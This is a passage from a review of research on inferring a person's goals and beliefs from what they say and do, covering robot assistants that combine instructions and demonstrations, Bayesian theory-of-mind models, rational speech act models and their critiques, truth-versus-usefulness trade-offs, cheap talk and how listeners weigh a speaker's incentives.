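The 100 people who judged the maze problems averaged 0.67. Using both words and actions also made the robot more helpful. In the mazes, plans based on words alone were 26 per cent longer than plans based on both, and those based on actions alone were 68 per cent longer. Sometimes the robot could help without knowing the goal. For example, when the human asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both gems the human might have wanted.

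These are the clearest results in favour of reading words and actions together, but the size of the advantage depends on the problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues varied how informative the words and actions were. In the mazes, they allowed the human only one instruction, because more would have made the goal too easy to infer, and the robot might not have needed to watch what the human did.

Ghose and colleagues found a similar result with a robot that helps with cooking. The robot has no fixed list of dishes to choose from, so a language model proposes possible goals as the work goes on. In 967 simulated sessions, its best guess from dialogue and actions together was right 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for a method that used only dialogue and 49.8 per cent for one that used only actions. When the robot could also ask questions, it asked about two per session and its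 accuracy rose to between 75 and 79 per cent. The answers therefore improved its best guess much more than watching the person's actions did.

Combining the evidence did help in other ways. Without asking anything, the robot had the right dish among its top three guesses 98 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the dialogue method. It also caused 4.9 unnecessary steps per session instead of 13.4, although some of that improvement probably came from planning ahead, which the dialogue method didn't do. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the researchers tried the system with real people only three times.

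### "Stay away" from what?

A robot may also need to learn a lasting preference, which it can apply when the objects have moved. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. A user guides the arm along a curved path and says, "Stay away." The path might mean that the user wants the mug far from the laptop, wants it close to the person, or just prefers a curved path. The instruction doesn't specify what to stay away from. But if the path bends away from the laptop, "Stay away from the laptop" explains both the path and the words.

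Masked IRL uses a language model to make this inference. The language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points, and rewrites the instruction to explain the difference. It then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the clarified instruction. If the user cares only about the laptop, for example, the person's position shouldn't affect the reward. The system learns a reward function with parameters $\theta$ by minimising a sum of two penalties:

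$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta)$$

The first penalty, which is standard in inverse reinforcement learning, is high when the reward function makes the demonstrations improbable. For the second, the system adds random noise to the numbers marked as irrelevant and penalises any resulting change in the reward. Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the second penalty and is unrelated to benevolence.

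Hwang and colleagues report that this method outperformed earlier methods that learn from demonstrations and language by up to 15 per cent, with up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. The reduction in demonstrations was measured in simulations with clear instructions, so it is evidence that a robot can use words to learn which parts of a demonstration matter.

The researchers tested vague instructions separately, also in simulation. For six preferences that each involved one object, a program generated commands that left out either the object ("Stay close") or what to do about it ("Table"). The language model's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time, averaged over five rounds. The researchers then trained the reward model on the most accurate round, so the results of that training are probably somewhat inflated. For the tests on a real robot arm, two experts guided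 the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Masked IRL again beat the earlier method, but these tests didn't include the vague instructions.

Using the demonstration to clarify an instruction can also lead the system to count the same evidence twice. If the user's hand happens to swerve around the table, the language model may interpret "Stay away" as "Stay away from the table". The clarified instruction then seems to confirm the demonstration, although the model based its interpretation on the same swerve.

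### Judging what someone believes

In the maze games, the human always knows where everything is. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) keeps that assumption and studies how people judge statements about a player's beliefs. The player looks for keys in closed boxes, and an observer who can't see inside them rates statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." If the player needs a red key and walks past box 1, the statement is probably false. Ratings from the paper's Bayesian model correlated at 0.92 with those of 100 participants.

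*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a second model, in which the player can have false beliefs. For every combination of a goal, an initial belief and an arrangement of the keys, the model updates the player's belief whenever the player sees inside a box. It then keeps the combinations that make the player's moves sensible. To judge a sentence, the model translates it into a claim about probabilities. The player "believes" something if they give it a probability of at least 0.75, and believes it "might" be true if they give it at least 0.2.

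In one scenario, the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty, and comes back towards box 3. Participants at first thought it fairly likely that the player believed box 3 was empty. Once the player turned back, they thought it much less likely that the player still believed this, but only a little less likely that the player had believed it at the start, since the player might have thought box 3 was empty or just less promising than box 2.

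Forty-two people wrote sentences about the player's beliefs in 20 scenarios like this one, and another 198 rated a selection of them. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.76. The version that assumed the player already knew where the keys were, which is equivalent to the earlier model, reached only 0.10. That assumption had worked very well when players were always right, but players in these scenarios could be wrong.

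The player in these experiments never speaks. The sentences come from onlookers, so the studies test how people interpret language about someone else's beliefs, not whether a listener can infer a belief from what the believer says. The correlations also measure whether the model agrees with human judges, not whether it is right about the player's mind. The experiments do show that a model can infer a belief and a goal together from a series of actions, if there are few possible goals and the player acts sensibly.

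### When agreement is worth something

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to words and actions together as much as to either alone, so a joint model also needs assumptions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state the most important one. They treat many kinds of behaviour as evidence of what a person wants, including demonstrations, instructions and switching a robot off, and show that their treatment of language is equivalent to RSA. To combine several observations $c_1, \ldots, c_n$, they multiply the probability of each one given the reward function $r$:

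$$P(c_1, \ldots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r)$$

Multiplying the probabilities of the words and the actions is correct only if the two are *conditionally independent*. In the kitchen, this means that if the onlooker already knew what the flatmate wanted, hearing what they said would not help predict which cupboard they would open. *MAVRL* (2026) also gives each type of feedback its own probability model and combines them with Bayes' rule. Jeon and colleagues point out that simple multiplication wastes evidence when people can choose how to give feedback, because the choice is itself informative. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has decided not to correct it or talk to it. A mistake that affects both words and actions is more dangerous than this lost evidence, because the observer counts the two as independent and becomes too confident.

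Suppose the coffee is in the left cupboard and the tea is in the right, and the onlooker knows this. The flatmate, who has a one-in-five chance of having mixed up the cupboards, opens the left one and says, "What I want is in here." If tea and coffee were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the flatmate wants coffee is 0.8 after they open the door and still 0.8 after they speak, because any mix-up would affect both the action and the sentence. An onlooker who treats the action and the sentence as independent evidence will calculate $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2)$, or 0.94.

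The flatmate could instead have opened the left cupboard and said, "I'm getting the tea." They could say this wherever they thought the tea was, so the mismatch suggests that they are mistaken about the cupboards. Here the onlooker learns the goal from the words and the belief from the action, as supporters of joint reading hope. But the flatmate might instead want the coffee and be lying. The onlooker could wait to see whether they take the coffee or try the other door.

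A joint model can allow for false beliefs by treating the belief $b$ as another unknown:

$$P(g,b \mid u,a) \propto P(g)\,P(b)\,P(u \mid g,b)\,P(a \mid g,b)$$

Words and actions now need to be independent only when the goal and the belief are both fixed, which gives the correct answer of 0.8 in the first kitchen example. In CLIPS, the speaker is never mistaken, and in the model of belief statements, the player can be mistaken but never speaks. Neither model has been tested on a speaker who may be wrong, which is the usual situation in a kitchen.

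Deception creates the same problem. As before, $q$ is the chance that someone who wants coffee admits it. Let $c$ be the chance that someone who lies about it also opens the tea cupboard to back up the lie, as people who really want tea always do. If the onlooker hears "I'm getting the tea" and sees the flatmate open the tea cupboard, then:

$$P(\text{wants tea}) = \frac{1}{1+(1-q)c}$$

When $q$ is 0.9 and liars always back up their lies ($c = 1$), the probability stays at 0.91, the same as from the words alone. It rises to 0.95 if liars back up their lies half the time, and to 0.99 if they do so one time in ten. An onlooker who treated the action as a second, independent test of honesty would also get 0.99.

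More evidence of the same kind doesn't help if the flatmate keeps pretending. *Too good to be true* (2016) describes a similar limit for witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is biased towards the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. After a certain point, more agreement makes guilt less likely, because independent witnesses would sometimes make mistakes.

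Actions are therefore most useful for detecting a lie when the lie is hard to act out. A flatmate who says he wants tea but actually wants coffee can easily open the tea cupboard, but he is less likely to make a cup of tea and drink it. Watching a speaker's actions doesn't protect the onlooker from an honest mistake, because a guide who wrongly thinks the left path is safe will recommend it and then walk down it herself.

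## Whether people choose their words as the models assume

To infer a speaker's belief and goal from a sentence, a listener needs a roughly correct idea of how the speaker chooses sentences. The best-known evidence that RSA describes real speakers comes from Frank and Goodman's game with coloured shapes. Their model closely predicted the listeners' bets. It did almost as well with a separate group of 206 people who bet on which of two words they would use for an object, with a correlation of 0.98 between its predictions and their bets. Researchers disagree about how much such a close fit shows.

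### How sharply a speaker chooses

In the earlier example of a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, a speaker who means the blue circle can say "circle", which fits one object, or "blue", which fits two. Frank and Goodman set the rationality parameter $\alpha$ to 1, so their speaker chooses words in proportion to how specific they are, and says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third.

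Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, objected that the close fit depended on this rule. In standard decision theory, a rational agent always takes the best option, so a rational speaker would say "circle" every time. Frank and Goodman might just as easily have assumed that, and their model would then have predicted very different bets. If all three objects are equally prominent, the predictions are:

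| $\alpha$ | Chance of saying "blue" for the blue circle | Listener's probability for the blue square after "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Very large | 0 | 1 |

Marcus and Davis suspected more broadly that researchers who build Bayesian models of thought report the tasks on which people look rational, and then pick the probabilities and rules that make a model fit. In one example, people guessed the length of a poem after hearing which line was a friend's favourite. The model assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. Marcus and Davis checked an online collection of favourite passages and found that these were generally first or last lines, which changes the model's predictions a great deal. In their *Supplement to "How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?"*,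 they stress that their alternative models are also probabilistic and have the same structure as the originals. So their evidence counts against particular modelling choices but leaves open whether some other Bayesian model is right.

Goodman and colleagues published a reply in 2015. A blog post about it, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014), calls the two charges "task selection" and "model selection". The 2012 paper has a fairly good defence against the second charge. Frank and Goodman fixed $\alpha$ at 1 because this gives a standard rule from the psychology of choice, not to improve the fit. Both decision rules also come from the same formula with different values of $\alpha$, so researchers can estimate $\alpha$ from data instead of arguing about it. But Marcus and Davis still seem right about the word "rational". Someone who says "blue" a third of the time, when "circle" would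 have left no doubt and taken no more effort to say, is not maximising utility.

Most researchers now estimate $\alpha$, and the results vary widely. Scontras and colleagues report that most published RSA models use values between 0 and 20. At 20, a listener who hears "blue" is practically certain that the speaker means the square. They add that $\alpha$ generally has no direct theoretical meaning and is hard to manipulate in an experiment, since telling participants that a speaker is more or less rational may lead them to make other inferences too. An $\alpha$ taken from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much to infer from a remark in another setting.

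### Literal listeners and mixed crowds

The table also shows how a model of pragmatic reasoning can fit the bets of people who don't reason pragmatically. With $\alpha$ at 1, the pragmatic listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.60 and the literal listener gives it 0.50. Both rule out the green square, and both can use the measured prominence of the objects, so most of the pattern in people's bets would look the same whichever listener they resembled.

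Later researchers ran similar one-round games on the web and compared the two listeners directly. RSA again fitted the responses closely, but no better than the literal listener did. People in the speaker's role chose informative words, but those in the listener's role rarely took this into account. In most conditions where pragmatic reasoning could have helped, RSA predicted that listeners would behave as if they weren't using it, which accounted for much of its success.

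This is a serious problem for the claim that the 2012 fit shows how listeners think. It is less of a problem for the claim that speech is informative, which depends mainly on speakers. If speakers choose informative words, an observer with a good model can learn from them even when ordinary listeners don't make the effort. People do make the effort in some tasks, such as working out a speaker's blind spot from the adjectives the speaker uses.

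Averages can also hide differences between speakers. Suppose a group says "circle" for the blue circle two thirds of the time. Everyone might choose it with that probability, or a third of them might always say "circle" while the rest pick either word at random. In the mixed group, the model's 0.60 probability that "blue" means the square is correct if the listener doesn't know which kind of speaker is talking. But it is too low for the speakers who always say "circle" for the circle, since their "blue" can only mean the square, and too high for the others, whose "blue" is equally likely to mean either shape.

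In a 2016 study, Degen and Michael Franke estimated how speakers and listeners of different types are distributed, and found that individuals differ in how deeply they reason about one another. Someone who wants to know what a particular person thinks therefore needs evidence about that person's habits. Listeners seem to learn these habits quickly. In an experiment that Scontras and colleagues describe, people changed their expectations about how a speaker used "might" and "probably" after very few examples.

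### Different settings, same predictions

Suppose researchers find that listeners who hear "blue" give the blue square a probability of 0.60. They might want to know how carefully these listeners think speakers choose, or how many steps of reasoning they take. The number alone can't settle either question:

| Listener | $\alpha$ | Extra cost of "circle" and "green" | Prominence of blue square relative to blue circle | Probability of blue square |
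|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons about a speaker who imagines a literal listener | 1 | 0 | Equal | 0.60 |
| Same | 2 | 0.35 | Equal | 0.60 |
| Goes one level deeper | 0.80 | 0 | Equal | 0.60 |
| Takes words literally | None | None | 1.5 times as prominent | 0.60 |

The listener in the third row reasons about a speaker who imagines a pragmatic listener instead of a literal one. The extra level strengthens the inference, and the lower $\alpha$ weakens it by the same amount. In this game, the listeners in the first and third rows respond identically to every word, so more rounds with the same objects could not distinguish them. Scontras and colleagues note that researchers have found this trade-off in real data, where the data determine neither the number of levels nor $\alpha$.

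Frank and Goodman could rule out the fourth row because they had measured prominence with a separate group. Measuring the prior is probably the best protection against this kind of ambiguity, but researchers can't always do it, and it doesn't help with costs. Scontras and colleagues distinguish a word that takes effort to say from one that is hard to recall. In the usual speaker rule, $\alpha$ multiplies the cost of effort but would not change the effect of ease of recall. If $\alpha$ is 1, a cost of 0.69 halves a word's weight in the speaker's choice, and so does being half as easy to recall. If $\alpha$ rises to 2, the word that takes effort falls to a quarter of its original weight, while the word that is harder to recall stays at half. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing careful and careless speakers, but would need a way to tell how careful a speaker is.

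The set of alternatives matters even more, because it can reverse the inference. If it never occurs to the speaker to say "circle", then someone who means the blue circle has to say "blue", while someone who means the blue square might say "square" instead. With $\alpha$ at 1, the probability that a speaker who says "blue" means the blue square falls to 0.33. Scontras and colleagues recommend using the experiment's alternatives where these are fixed, and otherwise choosing a set that the speaker or listener could plausibly have in mind.

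When a model fails, researchers can often repair it by adding an assumption. For example, people mention colours more often than they need to, which a speaker who avoids unnecessary words shouldn't do. Degen and colleagues explained this in 2020 by letting the model treat colour words as more reliable than size words. The explanation is plausible, since people may disagree more about what counts as small than about what counts as blue. But each added assumption is one more thing a listener must know about the speaker before inferring what the speaker believes.

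### Useful falsehoods

In the models of belief described earlier, the speaker mostly wants the listener to have accurate beliefs. People often want something else, such as to spare someone's feelings, and even a speaker with no such motive may prefer a useful falsehood to a truth that doesn't help the listener. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) mentions research in which people who were asked the time often rounded it to a multiple of five minutes, but gave the exact time to someone setting a watch. So a person who says "ten past three" may well believe it is eight minutes past.

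In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), the speaker may care about what the listener believes or about what the listener does. As in the mushroom example, $\theta$ is the list of values for each feature, $O$ is the set of objects on offer, and the listener chooses an object $a$ worth $R(a,\theta)$. Write $\pi_L(a \mid u,O)$ for the chance that the listener chooses $a$ after hearing $u$, and $a^*$ for the best object. The three utilities are:

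$$U_{\text{belief}}(u,\theta) = \ln P_L(\theta \mid u)$$

$$U_{\text{action}}(u,O) = \ln \pi_L(a^* \mid u, O)$$

$$U_{\text{combined}}(u,\theta,O) = \sum_{a \in O} \pi_L(a \mid u,O)\,R(a,\theta)$$

The *belief-oriented* speaker wants the listener to know the true values. The *action-oriented* speaker has already decided which object is best and wants the listener to take it. The *combined* speaker tries to give the listener beliefs that will lead to good choices on average, and so cares about which of the worse objects the listener might take by mistake.

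All three behave identically in a reference game like the 2012 one, because only one object is correct and the others are equally worthless. Informing the listener is then the same as getting the listener to choose the right object, so even a perfect fit in that game couldn't show whether speakers wanted to inform anybody.

The speakers come apart once every object has some value. Sumers and colleagues called games of this kind *signaling bandits*, after the "bandit" problems in which a learner chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Consider the earlier patch of three mushrooms, a spotted red one (worth 1), a striped red one (worth −1) and a solid blue one (worth −2). For a tourist who takes every message literally, with the same settings as before, some possible messages compare like this:

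| Message | True? | Tourist's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Spots are worth 1" | Yes | 0.77 |
| "Spots are worth 2" | No | 0.99 |
| "Red is worth 1" | No | −0.05 |
| "Red is worth nothing" | Yes | −0.67 |

Exaggerating the value of spots works better than telling the truth because the tourist sometimes chooses badly, and a larger number makes the right choice more obvious. The false claim about red at least steers the tourist away from the blue mushroom. The true claim about red is useless, but a belief-oriented speaker would be as willing to make it as to state the true value of spots.

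Sumers and colleagues simulated the three speakers with nine objects, which can form 84 different sets of three. Each speaker sent one message. In one simulation, the speakers chose it based only on the three objects in front of the listener, and in another, they chose it based on all nine.

| Speaker | True messages, thinking of three objects | Reward from those three | Reward across all sets | True messages, thinking of all nine | Reward across all sets |
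|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-oriented | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Action-oriented | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 | 44% | 0.75 |
| Combined | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 | 53% | 0.95 |

Speakers who cared about actions more than doubled the listener's immediate reward, mostly by saying false things, but their messages were slightly less useful than the truth in other situations. They were more honest when they considered more objects. When Sumers and colleagues had the combined speaker choose perfectly and consider all nine objects, it always told the truth, although its utility gives truth no value. A listener therefore can't conclude that a speaker who always tells the truth cares about honesty, because the speaker may only have found that the truth is more useful in the long run.

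### What people do when truth and usefulness conflict

Those speakers were simulated, but Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, ran two experiments with people. They gave the speaker separate utilities for truth and usefulness and combined them with a weight, written here as $\eta$:

$$U(u) = \eta\,U_{\text{useful}}(u) + (1-\eta)\,U_{\text{true}}(u)$$

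$U_{\text{useful}}$ is the tourist's average reward, as it is for the combined speaker. $U_{\text{true}}$ is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one, so a false message lowers the speaker's utility but is still possible, unlike in the basic RSA model, where the speaker never says anything false.

Participants played a tourist's guide who knew what every feature of a mushroom was worth. In the first experiment, they could choose any of 30 messages, made from six features and five possible values. Their choices reflected both truth and usefulness, and neither alone explained them. In the second experiment, participants saw one message at a time and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. Some messages were false but useful, and others were true but likely to lead the tourist to a bad mushroom. According to Liu and colleagues, participants with neutral instructions became more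 willing to endorse false messages as the messages became more useful. Sumers and colleagues call this a graded trade-off, since participants didn't simply put truth or usefulness first.

Other participants received instructions that favoured truth or usefulness. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, part of a library of linguistic theories written as computer code, lists the weights on usefulness that best fitted each group:

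| Instructions | Choosing from 30 messages | Saying one message or staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Favour truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Favour usefulness | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The instructions changed the weight a great deal, as they should if it measures what speakers are trying to do. But the weight also rose from 0.55 in the first task to 0.75 in the second when the instructions were neutral. Predicting the second task from the first task's weight would therefore have overestimated people's reluctance to say false things.

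A weight of 0.75 doesn't mean that a guide will usually lie. Suppose the guide sees the patch in the message table, and silence counts as neither true nor false and leaves the tourist choosing at random. Falsely saying "Red is worth 1" instead of staying silent gains 0.46 in weighted usefulness and loses 0.25 in weighted truth, so the guide prefers to say it. Exaggerating the value of spots instead of stating it correctly gains only 0.16 and loses 0.50, so the guide prefers to tell the truth. Whether a statement reflects a belief can therefore depend on whether the speaker had a true statement that was nearly as useful.

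The experiments were simpler than most situations in which people give advice. The guides knew all the values, had nothing to gain from misleading anyone, and could make only one statement about one feature. People who can speak freely might add "roughly" or explain themselves, and so need to say fewer false things.

### Beliefs about the other person

Speakers may also fail to say what they mean. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of conversation where each person keeps a model of their partner with three parameters. *Identity* determines what the partner is likely to mean and which words they are likely to use. *Fidelity* is how reliably the partner's words match what they mean, and *knowledge* is how much the partner seems to know. A listener uses this model of their partner to find the most likely message, and a speaker uses it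 to choose words that let the partner work out the message without too much effort.

Wu and Cai want to explain two seemingly opposite responses to partners who are less competent in a language. People rely less on such a partner's exact words when listening, but choose their own words more carefully when speaking. Both responses make sense if words are an unreliable channel between the two people. The listener relies more on what the partner probably meant, and the speaker makes the message harder to misunderstand.

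In one of the experiments they review, people who heard "the mother gave the candle the daughter" were more likely to assume that the speaker had left out "to" if the speaker had a strong foreign accent. Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a listener gives a 1 per cent chance to someone really meaning that the candle received the daughter. After the listener hears the sentence, the literal meaning has a probability of 0.67 if the speaker drops "to" once in 200 sentences, but 0.17 if the speaker drops it once in 20.

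The same doubt weakens the inferences that RSA was built to explain. In another study, a speaker had looked in a refrigerator and said "there are bananas and apples" without mentioning the pears. When participants explained the omission, they attributed it to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often for a non-native speaker as for a native one. An RSA model with no fidelity parameter can account for the omission only by what the speaker knew or wanted.

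Wu and Cai's model is a proposal based on existing findings, and they describe its separation of competence into fidelity and knowledge as a conjecture. They expect these two parameters to differ between adults speaking a second language, children and artificial partners, which researchers could test. If they are right, a listener can use a speaker's voice or accent to form a starting estimate of how to interpret them before hearing the sentence in question, although the estimate may be wrong for that person.

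### Reading a speaker through the wrong model

Suppose a tourist thinks a guide is equally likely to believe that spots are worth 1 or 2, and the guide then says "Spots are worth 2". A tourist who uses the basic RSA model becomes certain that the guide believes they are worth 2. But if three in ten of the guides who believe the lower value would exaggerate it to be helpful, the probability should be only 0.77. The calculation is the same as for the flatmate who might lie about wanting coffee. Believing the exaggeration does no harm to a tourist who only wants a good mushroom from this patch, but it misleads one who wants to know what the guide thinks. If the tourist later discovers that spots are worth 1, they can't tell from the remark whether the guide exaggerated on purpose or made a mistake.

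A listener who misjudges how carefully people choose their words will probably still favour the more likely meaning, but with too much or too little confidence. If the three coloured shapes are equally prominent and the words are equally easy to say, "blue" favours the blue square over the blue circle for any positive $\alpha$. But a listener who assumes an $\alpha$ of 4 when the speakers' $\alpha$ is 1 will be 89 per cent sure of the square and right only 60 per cent of the time. Hearing more speakers makes this worse. If three of them independently describe the same object as "blue", the correct probability for the square is 77 per cent, but this listener will put it above 99 per cent.

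## Whether listeners can detect a speaker's agenda

A listener who misjudges a speaker's goals may come to believe whatever the speaker wants them to, so this mistake can do more harm than misjudging how carefully the speaker chooses words. People who think speech reveals both beliefs and desires hope that listeners can infer honesty as well, while sceptics think listeners have to assume it. Economists have shown that listeners sometimes don't need a speaker to be honest, as long as they know what the speaker stands to gain.

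### Talk that costs nothing

A driver takes a car to a mechanic. The right amount to spend on repairs is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The mechanic knows the right amount but wants the driver to spend $50 more, because a breakdown would reflect badly on the garage. The driver knows about this $50 bias but can't check anything the mechanic says. Economists call this *cheap talk*, because speakers give up nothing by talking and aren't bound by what they say. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information it can convey.

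If the driver believed exact figures, the mechanic would add $50 to every one. The driver would expect this and subtract $50, so the mechanic would add $100, and so on until the figures meant nothing. A rougher statement can still be informative. Suppose the mechanic says only that the job is small, medium or large, and the driver spends the average for that category. To exaggerate, the mechanic has to move the job up a whole category, and the driver would usually spend more than the mechanic wants.

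In the standard version of the model, the amounts run from 0 to 1, so the mechanic's *bias* $b$ is 0.05. If the job is exactly on the border between two categories, the mechanic has to be indifferent between them. This happens only if each category is wider than the one below it by four times the bias:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + 4b$$

With a bias of 0.05, each category is 0.2 wider than the last. Three categories fit, with borders at 0.13 and 0.47, but four don't, because their widths would add up to at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6, or 1.2. A small job is therefore one that needs up to $133, and a medium job is one that needs between $133 and $467. The driver spends $67, $300 or $733, depending on which category the mechanic names. For a $100 job, the mechanic would like the driver to spend $150. That is closer to the $67 the driver spends after hearing "small" than to the $300 after "medium", so the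 mechanic says "small".

| Mechanic's bias | Most categories that can carry information | Reduction in the driver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 7 | 96% |
| $50 | 3 | 81% |
| $100 | 2 | 63% |
| $200 | 2 | 27% |
| $250 or more | 1 | 0% |

With a bias of 0.25, the second category would have to be wider than the first by the full length of the scale, so the mechanic can convey nothing. The other rows are upper limits, because the two can also settle into a pattern where the mechanic says anything and the driver ignores it.

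This mechanic's words carry information because the mechanic and the driver want nearly the same thing, even though the mechanic doesn't value honesty. The driver can interpret the words because the driver knows the mechanic's bias. A mechanic with a secret bias of $250 could use the same three words, and a driver who thought the bias was $50 would overspend. Crawford and Sobel's model therefore relies on an assumption about interests rather than honesty.

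Real people are more honest than the model predicts. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier laboratory experiments on cheap talk, in which speakers typically reveal more than they would if they cared only about money, yet listeners still trust them too much. One explanation is that many people dislike lying.

### When the listener knows what the speaker gains

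Psychologists use the term *vigilance* for how listeners adjust their trust to a speaker's competence, intentions and incentives. The idea comes from Dan Sperber and colleagues' *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), which called for research on how people match their trust to the speaker and the situation. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, studied this using the benevolence model that described the guides at the fork. In their simulations, a listener who knew the speaker was completely selfish learned nothing from a recommendation. They also asked 77 people about credit card recommendations, and trust fell as the speaker's bonus rose.

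In the model, this fall is due to what statisticians call *explaining away*. When either of two causes could have produced an event, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. Suppose a neighbour recommends a credit card. Half of all cards are good, and half of all cards pay a large bonus to anyone who recommends them, whether or not the card is good. The neighbour recommends a card nine times in ten if it is good or pays a bonus, and one time in ten otherwise. A listener who doesn't know whether there is a bonus should give the recommended card a 0.64 probability of being good. If the listener learns that there is no bonus, the probability rises to 0.90. If there is one, it falls to 0.50, because the bonus is enough to explain the recommendation.

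The same three researchers tested the model more thoroughly in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, which reports two preregistered studies. The first had 626 participants, who each read about a credit card, a house or a prescription. In the credit card story, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended the card and would receive no bonus, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated how much they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than others.

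Participants put more trust in people closer to them, and their trust in everyone fell as the bonus grew. The bonus reduced trust less when the speaker cared about them, as the model predicts. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.96 for the credit card, 0.94 for the house and 0.99 for the prescription. For individual participants, the correlation averaged 0.60.

In this study, a much cruder rule did about as well as the researchers' model. It takes how much the speaker cares about the listener and subtracts how much the speaker stands to gain. The rule has no adjustable parameters and the model has three fitted ones, yet each explained about 32 per cent of the variation in individual answers, and the rule scored slightly better on a standard measure of fit. The model was better at predicting how much each increase in the bonus would change a rating.

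The second study, with 555 participants, was designed to distinguish the model from the crude rule. The speaker's gain was now also good news for the listener. The credit card company split the bonus equally between them, houses with high commissions also came with steep discounts, and drug companies paid doctors according to how well their earlier patients had done. The crude rule predicts that larger payments should still reduce trust, whereas the model predicts that they should increase it. Ratings rose with the payments. The model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.96 in all three stories, while the crude rule's correlations were all negative.

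So people don't automatically distrust anyone who stands to gain. But greater trust in the speaker can't fully explain the higher ratings. Someone who will receive half of a $1,000 bonus has a reason to like the card even if they ignore the recommendation, and a steep discount makes a house a better deal no matter who mentions it. The researchers also told participants that the payoffs were linked, and excluded 83 people who didn't understand this.

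In both studies, the researchers told participants what the speaker would gain. Participants had to judge for themselves how much the speaker would care about them, but they based this on whether the speaker was a stranger or a partner. The recommendation was the same in all 16 cases, so its wording couldn't have revealed the speaker's motives. The studies are good evidence that people make sensible use of motives they know about, but they weren't designed to show whether people can discover those motives by listening.

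### Weak evidence that backfires

A prosecutor calls one witness, who has only circumstantial evidence. Taken by itself, the testimony makes the defendant look slightly more guilty. But a juror may reason that a prosecutor with anything better would have used it, and become less convinced of the defendant's guilt than before. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain it with an RSA speaker who wants to inform the listener and also to persuade them of some conclusion $s^*$, which may or may not be true:

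$$U(u,s) = \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + m \ln P_{L_0}(s^* \mid u)$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the speaker's wish to persuade. When $m$ is zero, the model reduces to the basic speaker with no utterance costs. As $m$ grows, the speaker becomes more likely to use the strongest argument available, so a weak argument becomes a sign that the speaker had nothing stronger.

One test of this is a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but a judge can't. One contestant wins money if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is less. Each may show the judge one of the five sticks, so neither can lie.

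The first contestant wants the average stick length to be above five inches. The next table gives the probability that it is, after this contestant shows a stick. The table assumes that all whole-inch lengths are equally likely, so the probability is 0.47 before anyone shows a stick.

| Stick shown | Judge who thinks the contestant picked at random | Judge who thinks the contestant picked the longest |
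|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 7 inches | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 8 inches | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 9 inches | 0.74 | 0.69 |

If six inches is the longest of the five, the other four would have to be nearly as long to bring the average above five. Even an eight-inch stick very slightly lowers the probability.

Barnett and colleagues analysed the answers of 723 people. Participants first predicted which stick from an example set each contestant would show, and then acted as the judge. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick only one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, they moved away from the contestant's conclusion, to an average of 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining third, who had expected a less extreme stick, stayed at 50.

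Theories that explain the effect without reasoning about the speaker don't predict this difference between the groups. The statistical comparison of whole models was less decisive, since the best RSA version beat the best rival by much less than the uncertainty in either score. Barnett and colleagues also note that they didn't control what participants expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Everyone had to think about the contestants' choices before judging them, which may have prompted some people to reason about the speaker when they otherwise wouldn't have.

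### Selective truths

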